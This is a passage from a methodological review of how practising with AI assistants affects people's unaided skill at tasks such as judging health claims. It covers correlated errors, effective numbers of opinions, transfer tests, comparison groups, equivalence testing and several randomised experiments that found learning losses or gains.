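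Votes are independent here if, once we know the right answer, knowing one person's vote doesn't help us predict another's. When people all consult the same AI, their votes aren't independent. Karge analyses a model in which each voter adopts the answer of a common "opinion leader" with probability π, and otherwise uses their own judgement. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, any two votes have a correlation of π². So if a hundred trainees each followed the assistant half of the time, any two of their votes would have a correlation of 0.25, even if the trainees never spoke to each other.

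We can convert such a correlation into an *effective number of opinions*. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the variance of a single score. The average of m independent scores has a variance of v/m. If each pair of n scores has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is instead

(v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

Setting the two equal gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r). With 100 people and r = 0.4, this is 100/40.6, or about 2.5. Increasing the group to 10,000 trainees would barely change m, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.5 here.

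The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that each vote counts equally. Since r is the correlation between users, we can't use the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues found between people and a model. To estimate r, an assessor could randomly choose some trainees to use the assistant, then measure the average correlation between pairs in each group. Some correlation will remain without the assistant, because many people get the same hard claims wrong. If the average correlation is 0.1 without the assistant and 0.4 with it, using the assistant reduces the number of effective opinions among 100 trainees from about 9 to 2.5.

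The effective number describes how much the group's average varies, not how often its majority is right. Suppose the trainees and the assistant are each right 70% of the time, and a quarter of the trainees follow the assistant on any claim. The correlation is 0.0625, so even a huge group counts as only 16 independent people, whose majority would be right about 95% of the time (settling ties by a coin flip). But when the assistant is wrong, 70% of the three quarters who don't follow it still get the claim right. That is 52.5% of the whole group, so the majority of a large enough group would almost always be right.

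That changes once more than about 29% of the group follow the assistant, because fewer than half are then right when it is wrong. At r = 0.4, about 63% follow it, so the majority of a very large group is right only when the assistant is. The assistant is right 70% of the time, so a vote among thousands of trainees would be no more accurate than a single trainee.

### When there is no reference answer

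Some claims have no reference answer yet, perhaps because the only trial is still running. The assessor can mix them with similar claims that researchers have already settled, measure how often people and the AI system make the same error on the settled claims, and assume that the rate is about the same for the others. This works badly if the other claims are unsettled because they are harder.

He can also look for shared errors without knowing the right answer, by testing how answers change. He can show the trainee and the assistant two versions of a trial report, identical except that one has ten times as many participants. Both should be more confident in the result of the larger trial, whether or not the claim is true. If neither is, they share the mistake of ignoring trial size.

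If two parties disagree on 12% of yes-or-no claims, one of them must be wrong on each of those claims, so their error rates add up to at least 12%. They could also both be wrong on every claim they agree on, so agreement puts no upper limit on their error rates.

In a larger group, too little disagreement can be a warning sign. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should disagree. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will oppose the majority on about 61% of questions. A group that disagrees much less often may share errors, but the questions may also just be easy. For example, five independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time are unanimous on 59% of questions, but five who are each right only 70% of the time could be unanimous just as often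 if they share enough errors.

Sasahara and colleagues also list methods that infer how accurate advisers are from the pattern of their answers. A simple version uses three judges whose errors are unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, if judges i and j are right with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ and agree at a rate of aᵢⱼ, then

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

The three pairs give three equations, enough to solve for the three accuracies. If the trainee agrees with each of two AIs on 62% of claims, and the AIs agree with each other on 68%, the solution is an accuracy of 70% for her and 80% for each AI.

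Shared errors can make this method's estimates badly wrong. Suppose those accuracies are correct, but the two AIs make many of the same mistakes and so agree with each other on 92% of claims. The trainee still agrees with each AI on 62%. The method now estimates accuracy at 96% for the AIs and 63% for the trainee, because it takes the AIs' agreement with each other as evidence of accuracy. If the assessor could get reference answers for just 50 of the claims from a separate source, he would probably find that each AI got about 40 right, rather than the 48 the method predicts.

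## Designing a test of skill without the AI

If the trainee judges 100 claims without the assistant, her score shows how well she judges them now, but not how a year with the assistant affected that skill, because nobody knows how she would have scored after a year of practising some other way. To find out, an assessor has to decide which skill to test, on which new claims, after how long, with what other help, and compared with whom.

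### Which skill, and which new claims

Testing the trainee on the sports drink again would be a mistake, because she may remember the verdict. Trattner distinguishes storing an answer, such as "the drink works", from learning a rule that applies to any topic, such as checking who took part in a study. *Transfer* is applying what one has learned to new cases. It is near if the new cases resemble the practised ones and far if they don't.

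Psychologists have argued for a century about whether far transfer happens. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blame much of the confusion on studies that use "transfer" to mean different things, and they describe nine dimensions on which such studies vary. Three concern what people transfer: how general the learned skill is, whether the test looks for a change in speed, accuracy or approach, and how much it requires people to remember. The other six concern the context: the subject, the place, the time since learning, the purpose of the task, whether people work alone or with others, and the format, such as writing or speaking. Because so much can vary, Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

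The main test should not prompt the trainee to use what she knows, because nobody will prompt her at work. According to *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, students have to recognise that something they know is relevant, recall it accurately and then apply it. The question "who took part in this trial, and does it matter?" does the first two steps for her. If she gets 90% of such questions right but only 60% when asked only for a verdict, she knows the rule but often doesn't notice when she needs it.

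Trattner's protocol for testing what people retain from checking claims with AI groups new claims into near, intermediate and far. The table has one item of each kind and assumes that trainees practised the rule on randomised trials of foods and drinks. The far item is Trattner's own example.

| Distance | Claim | Only evidence | Difference from practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | A protein bar reduces muscle soreness in people over 70 | A randomised trial in university rowers | A new product and new groups of people |
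| Intermediate | Most adults in the city take a vitamin supplement | A survey of customers leaving health-food shops | A survey instead of a trial |
| Far | A reading app improves reading in adults learning a second language | A randomised trial in children learning a second language | Education instead of nutrition |

The correct answer to all three is "insufficient evidence", so each needs a matching version in which the study covered the right people. Otherwise a trainee who always withholds judgement would get full marks.

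*Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, a study of memory training, reports that Barnett and Ceci expect transfer to be most likely when people go from a general principle to a specific task, the new task makes similar demands, and it requires little memory. A trainee who learned to check who took part in a trial is therefore more likely to do well on the reading app task than one who learned to be wary of trials in athletes.

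The labels in the table describe only the subject and the kind of evidence. If the trainee answers all three items at her usual desk the morning after practice, the test is near in place, time and format. If a colleague phoned her with the reading-app claim six months later and she got it wrong, the assessor could not tell whether the topic, the delay or the phone call caused the error. He should change one dimension at a time where he can. He also needs several claims of each kind, because even a thousand people's answers to a single claim may mostly reflect something odd about that claim.

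### How long to wait, and what help to allow

People can do well right after practice because the rule is still fresh in their minds. In his protocol, Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days before testing, and adding later tests if people will use the AI repeatedly at work or in education. A test after one week can't show that a skill lasts for months. In his simulations of how people learn from checking claims, the differences between ways of practising were larger after 90 days than after 7, though these results come from a model, not from people.

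Taking a test is also practice, so someone tested after a week may do better at three months than they would have otherwise. If the assessor wants to know how long the skill lasts without that practice, they should test some people only after a week and others only after three months.

An *unassisted test* excludes the AI under study and any equivalent one, but it can allow other sources. A trainee needs the full trial reports to show that she can judge evidence, because without any documents she is mostly showing what she remembers. The assessor should allow the sources that people will have when they need the skill, and give every group the same ones. Open web search is awkward because many search engines show an AI-written answer above the results. A fixed folder of articles avoids this problem but doesn't test whether the trainee can find good sources herself.

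### Four ways of practising

To learn what practising with the AI did, the assessor needs a *comparator*, a group that spent the same time on something else. Trattner's protocol first tests everyone without AI, then randomly assigns them to one of four groups:

- Answer first: the AI gives its verdict and explanation before people record a judgement.
- Evidence first: the AI shows the evidence, and people have to judge the claim before they see the same verdict and explanation.
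- Active practice: people check similar claims without AI, with the same other resources.
- No additional practice: people spend the same time on an unrelated activity.

Comparing the AI group with people who did no extra practice shows whether practising with the AI was better than nothing. Comparing it with people who practised without the AI shows what people gained or lost by using the AI instead of doing the work themselves. The second comparison matters more for a service that would otherwise train people without the AI.

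The two AI groups differ in more than the order of events. People in the evidence-first group make an extra judgement, may spend longer on each claim and get a chance to revise. If they do better later, the assessor can credit the whole procedure but can't tell which part helped. Showing them the evidence first also doesn't guarantee that they read it.

Straight after practice, people in the AI groups judge new claims, and whether they have the AI is randomised for each claim. This avoids a problem in one of Trattner's own studies, where people had the AI for the first four claims but not the last four, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference between the two sets. After the delay, all four groups judge another set of new claims without the AI. At the end, the assessor gives them reliable corrections.

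The immediate check can affect the delayed test because people in the AI groups see more advice during the check. Trattner suggests randomly choosing some people in every group to skip the check. Their delayed scores then show the effect of practice alone, but the study needs more participants. A small study can leave the check out.

### The later effect of practice and the immediate effect of the tool

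The protocol estimates two quantities. Let Y be 1 if a person judges a claim correctly and 0 if not, and let E stand for the average over people and claims. Trattner calls the first the *Epistemic Transfer Effect*:

ETE(c, k) = E[Y_later(c) − Y_later(k)].

This is how much better people would do on the delayed test after practising in way c than after spending the time on the comparator k. Nobody can do both, but random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the difference between their scores estimates the effect. The second quantity is the tool-removal cost:

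TRC(c) = E[Y_now(c, with the AI) − Y_now(c, without it)].

It is how much having the AI improves people's answers now, after they have all practised in the same way.

Trattner gives a hypothetical case. On the delayed test, people score 70% after practising with the AI, 70% after active practice and 60% after no additional practice. In the immediate check, having the AI adds 20 percentage points. The delayed effect of practising with the AI is then

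70 − 60 = +10 points against no additional practice, and

70 − 70 = 0 points against active practice.

Practising with the AI was therefore better than not practising, and as good as practising by hand. A study with only one of these comparators would have found either a clear gain or no gain, and either finding would have been correct. Trattner calls it "verification on loan" when people have an advantage over a comparator now but not later. People here still did 10 points better than those who hadn't practised, so they did keep something, though the phrase might suggest otherwise.

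Neither comparison shows that anyone improved on their earlier score. Everyone's score may have dropped since the first test, with the largest drop in the group that did no extra practice.

### Why a large drop does not prove dependence

A drop in score when people lose the AI doesn't by itself show that they have become dependent on it. Suppose people who practised with the AI score 90% with it and 70% without it right after practice. People who practised by hand might also score 70% without the AI and 90% with it, even though they couldn't have become dependent on a tool they had never used.

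The drop also depends on how good the tool is. If the developer improves the AI and people now score 95% with it, the drop grows to 25 points although nobody's own skill has changed. The drop can also be small when people have lost a lot of skill. If a year with a mediocre assistant lowered people's unaided accuracy from 80% to 65%, and they score 68% with it, the drop is only 3 points.

To show dependence, an assessor has to compare people's unaided scores with their own earlier scores or with the scores of people who practised by hand, so the protocol includes a hand-practice group. If people scored 62% on the delayed test after practising with the AI and 70% after practising by hand, and the study was large enough to rule out a trivial difference, that would be good evidence that practising with the AI had left them 8 points worse off than practising by hand would have. They might still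 have learned something. If they also scored below the group that did no extra practice, the AI probably harmed their skill rather than just teaching them less than hand practice would have.

Showing that people have become less skilled than they used to be is harder. The first and last tests have to use different claims, and if those in the last test are more difficult, scores will fall even if skill doesn't. To balance this out, the assessor can give half of each group claim set A first and set B last, and the other half the reverse. The assessor still needs a group that didn't use the AI, because people also forget things for other reasons.

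These are averages. They can show that a training programme makes people dependent without showing which of them it affected.

### How the results can mislead

Reused claims are a problem even when the assessor rewords them. A trainee who remembers that the sports drink was tested on athletes will recognise an "isotonic beverage" tested on "competitive runners". Trattner recommends comparing the wording and meaning of test claims with those of the practised ones, and having a person review them too.

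People who drop out can create a difference between groups or hide one. Suppose each group has 100 people, half of whom would score 80% and half 50%, so both would average 65%. Twenty of the weaker people leave the AI group because they find the test frustrating without the tool, and twenty of the stronger people leave the hand-practice group because they are bored. The AI group now averages 69% and the hand-practice group 61%. Both groups lost twenty people, so equal return rates don't show that the comparison is fair. The assessor should report who left each group and how they scored on the first test, then work out how the result would change if the missing people had done much better or worse than those who stayed.

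Secret AI use during the test is especially likely to hide dependence, because people who practised with an assistant may be the most tempted to open one. If they would average 62% unaided, but a fifth of them use an AI and score 90%, their average rises to about 68%. Compared with people who practised without AI and honestly average 70%, they then appear to be about 2 points behind instead of 8. Supervised tests are the safest remedy. In remote tests, the assessor can record signs of outside help but will miss some cases. Excluding everyone suspected of cheating may leave groups that are no longer comparable.

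A difference between groups that is "not significant" does not show that the AI did no harm, because a small study will often fail to detect a real loss of skill. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, an article from 2026, reports that researchers still routinely make this mistake.

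*Equivalence testing* deals with this problem. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that statistics can't show that an effect is exactly zero, but can show that it is too small to matter. Before seeing the data, the assessor chooses the smallest difference he would care about, such as 5 points in either direction. He then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of 5 points or more and one to rule out a gain that large. If both succeed, he can treat the groups as equivalent. At the usual 5% error rate, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5.

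Suppose the AI group scores 2 points lower than the hand-practice group, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 12 points.

| People per group | 95% interval | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −6.3 to +2.3 | −5.6 to +1.6 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 400 | −3.7 to −0.3 | −3.4 to −0.6 | Yes | Yes |

The smaller study is inconclusive. In the larger one, practising with the AI probably reduced people's skill without it, but by less than the assessor decided would matter.

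Narrow margins require large studies. With these scores and no true difference, about 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. Trattner calculates that a test of his own theory would need about 530 people per group for a margin of 2 points, and about 2,100 for a margin of 1 point. A training department with 30 trainees can't use this method to show that its assistant is harmless, and should report the result as uncertain.

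### How fast people learn something new

A test that people take without help can miss some of what they have learned. Bransford and Schwartz, in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), call such tests "sequestered problem solving", because the tests shut people off from help the way courts isolate juries. They propose also testing *preparation for future learning*, which is how well earlier experience helps people learn something new when they have resources and feedback.

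In one of Bransford and Schwartz's studies, fifth graders and college students planned how to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups' plans were far from adequate, and none of the students mentioned that young eagles might imprint on the humans who fed them. But when the students were asked what they would want to find out, the fifth graders' questions were mostly about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students were much more likely to ask about habitats and predators. Bransford and Schwartz infer that the college students' education had prepared them to learn about eagles. That is plausible, but the college students were also many years older, and the researchers didn't report whether the college students went on to learn faster.

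Another experiment did measure later learning. Some college students looked for patterns in simplified data from memory experiments, while others summarised a textbook chapter about the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture. Those who had analysed the data were much better at predicting the results of a new experiment. A third group, which analysed the data twice but heard no lecture, did very poorly. If the researchers had tested everyone before the lecture, they could have concluded that analysing the data was a waste of time.

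An assessor can adapt this design by adding a short lesson to the delayed test. Suppose the trainees have never learned that a change in a proxy measure, such as cholesterol, doesn't show a change in the outcome people care about, such as heart attacks. The assessor randomly gives half of each practice group a lesson on this, then tests everyone on new claims without AI.

| Practice | No lesson | Lesson | Gain from the lesson |
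|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| With the AI | 50% | 62% | 12 points |

With these invented scores, the groups would do equally well on a test without the lesson, although people who practised by hand learned twice as much from the lesson. Perhaps they were more used to looking for weaknesses in a study. The assessor should allow enough time for the benefit to appear. Bransford and Schwartz describe research in which experience with one text editor helped people learn another, much more on the second day than on the first.

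### If people will always have the AI

Some people object that tests without the AI are artificial. Accountants aren't judged on their long division, and a trainee who will have the assistant for her whole career may never need to work without it. Bransford and Schwartz's point that employers expect new staff to use books, software and colleagues gives this objection some support.

The objection holds when the tool is reliably available, people don't have to catch its mistakes, and they don't need the skill to learn something else. As Trattner puts it, "A calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic." In such cases, the assessor should mainly measure how well people do with the tool. A poor score without the tool is no reason to change their training.

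The objection fails when the person's job is to check the AI. Having the assistant available doesn't help the trainee notice when its verdict is wrong, and a second AI may make the same mistake. The objection also fails if the service has to keep working during an outage, or if trainees handle confidential claims that they may not enter into the assistant.

A person may need to keep some of the skills in a job but not others. The trainee may never again need to search a database of trials by hand, so the service can let that skill decline. She does need to ask who took part in a trial, because otherwise she can't tell when the assistant has failed to consider it. A good test would therefore give her the trials and withhold only the assistant's verdict. Like a test with planted errors, it should use settled or simulated claims, because withholding help from a real decision could also do harm.

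A trainee who does well without the assistant may still miss its errors when she uses it. Trattner's model predicts that people with better unaided judgement will reject more of an assistant's wrong verdicts, provided they check as often as before, but he hasn't tested this on people. If the service relies on trainees to catch errors, the assessor should also test whether they catch planted ones.

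## What tests without the AI have found

Several research teams have let people practise with an AI system and then tested them without it. In some experiments, these people did worse than people who had practised without AI, and in others they did better. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, compared their own results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and calculated an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 57th percentile. But some of these experiments tested systems that researchers had restricted or adapted for teaching, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of practising with an ordinary chatbot.

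### Losses after practising with AI

In one of the largest experiments, Bastani and colleagues (2025) followed about 1,000 Turkish high school students for a semester and let some of them use GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to Rismanchian and colleagues, students with unrestricted access did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on an exam without AI, which they took right after practice in the same session. The loss was 0.19 standard deviations, which is small compared with the usual differences between students. Another group used a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and Trattner reports that this largely avoided the loss.

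Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger loss among programmers. They had 52 developers write two short programs with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Everyone could search the web, and a random half also had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write all of the code. Right afterwards, they all took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged about 50% and the others about 67%. The paper also reports the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.

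Developers who used the assistant learned less and, on average, weren't significantly faster. The gap in learning was largest on questions about finding errors in code. That makes sense if people learn to debug by making mistakes, because the median developer ran into three errors without the assistant and only one with it.

The same researchers also found it hard to keep AI out of a test. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people in the group meant to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings lowered this only to about 25%, so the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

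*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people lost access to the AI after only 10 to 15 minutes. In one, 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems, and 191 of them, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solutions already loaded. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%. Since there was no penalty for wrong answers, the researchers take skipping as a sign that people had become less persistent.

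This experiment has a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass the practice problems by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If the two groups were equally able at the start, about 42 people stayed in the AI group who would have been excluded had they been in the control group. If those 42 solved none of the final problems, the AI group would have averaged about 56% even if practising with AI had no effect on anyone. That is almost exactly the average the researchers found.

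In their next experiment, they avoided the problem by screening people with a short test before anyone used the AI. Among the remaining 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a loss of about 6 points (95% interval roughly 1 to 12). The AI group also skipped more often (10% against 7%), but that difference was not significant. A third experiment, with 168 people and reading comprehension questions, found a larger loss (76% against 89%) and more skipping (8% against 1%). The evidence is fairly good that brief practice with AI lowers scores immediately afterwards, but weaker that it makes people give up.

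Practising with AI can also slow people down without making them less accurate. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. During a 20-minute practice round, two of three randomly assigned groups could request help from a simulated AI that was always right. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and each request revealed one object's position but deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points.

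In a final round without help, the three groups were about equally accurate. But people who could buy cheap help during practice took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who practised without help and 87 for those whose help was expensive. An assessor who recorded only accuracy would have missed this difference. All three groups placed more objects correctly per minute than they had before practising.

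### Gains after practising with AI

Contractor and Reyes had 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, spend up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing while writing an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI and gave them ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o. The others could search the web and read, but not use AI. Both groups then took a short test without any help.

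The students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and those with access to it scored 6.7 points higher, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations. A week later, on new questions about the same topic, the students without AI got 49.5% right and the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. This was also a gain of 0.27 standard deviations because scores varied less on the second test. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 9.6 points, so the lasting gain could be large or trivial. The AI group's second essays, written without AI, also had better style and kept closer to the question, but their overall quality was not significantly higher.

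About a third of the students who could use AI didn't, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than 0.27. But students with access to AI were 12.6 points more likely to break the rules on the first test, and the researchers estimate that cheating could account for up to a third of the immediate gain. Cheating would hardly explain why the same students scored higher on different questions a week later.

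The other clear gain is in writing. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, randomly assigned people to practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. On a writing test without AI a day later, those who had practised with the tool had improved more. Contractor and Reyes put the difference at 0.41 standard deviations. The AI group had also spent less time practising, typed less and reported less effort.

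People are poor at predicting these effects. Lira and colleagues asked a separate group to forecast the result, and that group expected practice with AI to impair learning. At Middlebury, students who hadn't been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25 points, about five times the actual gain.

The type of task doesn't explain why some studies find gains and others losses. Contractor and Reyes cite a programming study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) that found a gain of 0.41 standard deviations when people had to modify code a week later, whereas Shen and Tamkin found a loss among developers. Karny and colleagues (2024), whose work Trattner summarises, found neither a gain nor a loss after people used AI in a decision-making task.

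### Two declines with no comparison group

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested 67 people three times over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news items were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer. Their accuracy on the same items was on average 21 percentage points higher after these discussions. They then judged new items without the chatbot, and their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

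The researchers conclude that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation. But everyone in the study used the AI, so nobody knows how people would have done after four weeks of judging news without it. Boredom or harder items later in the study might also explain the result. The researchers list the lack of a group without AI as a limitation.

The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since they last used the chatbot. Performance on these fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 to a gain of 1.7. A large improvement seems unlikely, unless the later items were harder or people would otherwise have got worse. But the result is also compatible with no change, so it is much better evidence that the chatbot failed to teach people than that it harmed them.

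The decline at the end of the sessions was almost entirely on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 26 points. Accuracy on real items barely changed, but it should have risen if people had simply become more willing to call things real. So they probably became worse at telling real from fake, at least at the end of a session. Either tiredness or reliance on AI could cause this.

A colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) raises the same problem. It measured how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Trattner reports that they found them in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill, but their patients or workload may also have changed. Clinics that didn't adopt AI would have made a useful comparison. If their detection rate had fallen by 4 points over the same months,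 AI could plausibly account for only 2 of the 6 points.

### Who makes the decision

The experiments' results might differ because people learn less about a task when the AI makes the key decision for them. Bastani and colleagues provide some of the best randomised evidence for this. Students who got hints still had to solve the problems, and they largely avoided the loss. But teachers had designed the hints, so the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than whether they gave solutions.

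A chess experiment by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared recommendations with prompts to pay attention. About 300 players, including 36 with master titles, from 55 countries played full games. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help. Recommended moves helped most at the time, but afterwards the players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Prompts helped less at first, but players chose better moves afterwards. Overall, players did better with either kind of help than with none.

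The later moves came in the same games, so this did not test what players had learned. A player who accepts a brilliant move may also end up in a position she would never have reached alone and doesn't understand. She would then struggle even if her skill were unchanged.

How much prompts help also depends on what people already know. Prompts gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of recommended moves, but weaker players gained less. Similarly, an experienced reviewer at the health-information service who saw "take care with this trial" might check who took part, while a new trainee might not know what to look for.

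Trattner cites a study that predates most of these experiments, in which Gajos and Mamykina (2022) looked at what people learn incidentally while using AI and found that the form of assistance matters. He also describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2025) in which people chose exercises. Contrastive explanations, meaning explanations of why one option is better than another, improved people's unaided choices straight afterwards more than one-sided explanations did.

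Much of the other evidence comes from observing how people chose to use an AI. In Shen and Tamkin's study, seven developers asked the assistant only conceptual questions and averaged 65% on the quiz, about the same as the developers without AI. Four who had it write all their code averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference.

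Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their second experiment on fractions. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% of those who had asked for hints and 77% of the control group. But 37 people in the AI group said they had never used it, and they solved 89%. They had practised in much the same way as the control group, so using AI cannot explain why they scored 12 points higher. They may have been better at fractions or more motivated, or the difference may be due to chance.

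The people who asked for answers scored 12 points lower than the control group, and a difference in ability or motivation could also explain that. All the groups had similar scores on the test before practice, but that test had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences.

Of the Middlebury students who used AI, 49% mostly had it explain things and 32% had it do the work. Students who had AI do the work wrote better essays than the control group while they had it, by 0.54 standard deviations, but their essays were no better a week later without it. On the knowledge test a week later, students who had AI explain things scored 0.29 standard deviations above the control group, and those who had it do the work scored 0.19 above. Neither lead was statistically significant by itself, and the difference between them is small enough to be chance.

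The newest of these studies is *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), by Li, Bianchi and colleagues. They had 139 people solve Connect Four puzzles and 111 solve Othello puzzles with GPT-5.5, then try similar puzzles without it. The assistant always had the best next move and would reveal it on request. People who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to do better on the later puzzles (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22).

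Good players may simply have more thoughts to share. The researchers excluded people who called themselves skilled or who confidently found the right first move, but they had no other measures of ability from before the AI appeared.

Wu and colleagues also found that people who worked on each puzzle for longer before asking for help improved more. The number of requests made no clear difference after accounting for that time and for initial ability. This suggests that an assessor should record what people do before they ask for help, as well as how often they ask. But the study randomised only the price of help, not how long people tried first, so trying for longer may not have caused the improvement.

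These patterns fit the idea that people learn by making decisions themselves, but they don't show that a trainee would learn more if her supervisor told her to ask for explanations instead of verdicts. Testing that requires assigning people at random to different ways of using the AI. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Hou and colleagues (2026) in which guided study with AI worked better than unguided access. That result is closer to what a supervisor would need to know.

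### Answers, hints, prompts and examples

In the cover-letter experiments, people who practised with an AI tool that did much of the writing learned more than people who did all of it themselves. This is evidence against the idea that people learn only what they do themselves. In a second experiment, Lira and colleagues added a group who only saw an AI-written cover letter and couldn't edit it. This group did as well as those who practised with the tool, who again did better than those who practised alone. The tool probably helped by showing people a good letter.

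Someone who reads that the answer to a fraction problem is 7/24 learns nothing about how to solve it, whereas a good cover letter shows most of what a writer needs to imitate. The table applies this difference, and the findings on hints and prompts, to a trainee who checks health claims.

| Help | What the trainee would see | What experiments have found |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Insufficient evidence" | Worse exam results in school mathematics |
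| Hint | "Who took part in this trial?" | Little or no loss in school mathematics |
| Prompt | "Take care with this claim" | Better later moves in the same chess game |
| Example | A reviewer's full reasoning about another claim | Better cover letters a day later |

These findings come from different tasks, so the table doesn't rank the four kinds of help. A hint might work better than an example for a trainee who knows the rule but forgets to apply it, and worse for one who has never learned it. An example also might not teach a trainee to judge evidence. People can imitate a good letter without being able to say what makes it good, but to judge a new claim, a trainee has to notice what is missing from the evidence. To compare the four kinds directly, an assessor could randomly assign trainees to get answers, hints, prompts or examples on the same claims, then test them all on new claims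 without help.

### Comparison groups, timing and incentives

The experiments also differ in what the comparison group did and in when the test came.

| Study | What the comparison group did | When the test came | Unaided result after practising with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Practised without AI | Right afterwards | 17% lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote the same programs with web search | Right afterwards | About 15 to 17 points lower |
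| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solved the same problems and saw the solution after a mistake | Right afterwards | 6 points lower |
| Wu and colleagues | Solved puzzles and saw each solution | Right afterwards | Equally accurate, but slower if help was cheap |
| Contractor and Reyes | Read, searched the web and wrote an essay | Right afterwards and a week later | 6.7 and 5.1 points higher |
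| Lira and colleagues, first experiment | Wrote cover letters alone | A day later | Better letters |

AI looks better when it is compared with a poor alternative. In a randomised experiment by Lira and colleagues, people who practised with the AI tool did better than those who practised alone, but no better than those who read a good example. Unlike those who practised alone, people who worked on fractions without AI saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so they had something to learn from. But a weak comparison group can't explain the gain at Middlebury, where the students without AI had a prepared introduction to the topic and could search the web.

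Timing can't explain the conflict by itself either. The losses all appeared straight after practice, but Contractor and Reyes found a gain both then and a week later. Timing may still affect the size of a loss. People who lose an assistant without warning may need a few minutes to get used to working alone, and a test of three problems would measure their performance before they had adjusted. Liu and colleagues partly allowed for this in their second experiment by giving the control group a sidebar of worked solutions and removing that too. None of these studies randomly varied the delay, so it isn't known whether the 6-point loss on fractions would last a day.

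The tests also measured different things. At Middlebury, students answered new questions about a topic they had already studied, which tested their knowledge of that topic. The fraction problems tested whether people could carry out a procedure on new numbers. A trainee could similarly learn a lot about sports drinks from an assistant without getting better at judging the next claim.

People may also have used AI differently because they had different reasons to learn. Shen and Tamkin paid their developers a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could. Liu and colleagues also paid people the same amount whatever they scored. But Contractor and Reyes rewarded correct test answers with lottery tickets, and told students beforehand that their performance would affect their earnings. Students who want to do well on a test have a reason to ask for explanations, while developers in a hurry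 have a reason to ask for code. This might explain much of the conflict, but none of these experiments randomly varied the incentive to learn.

The Middlebury students had a fixed time to learn and little else to do, and those with AI spent about as long on the task as those without. Outside the laboratory, people often use AI to finish sooner. Rismanchian and colleagues found that the time college students spent learning from mathematics word problems fell by 27%, relative to graph problems, over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimated that AI raised their homework scores but lowered their exam scores. The losses were concentrated among students who finished homework unusually quickly and got high marks for it. Neither study assigned AI use at random, but both suggest that the gain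 at Middlebury might disappear if students used AI to save time.

None of the main experiments included people who didn't practise, so the losses don't show whether people who practised with AI still learned something.

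## Testing whether people can judge weak evidence

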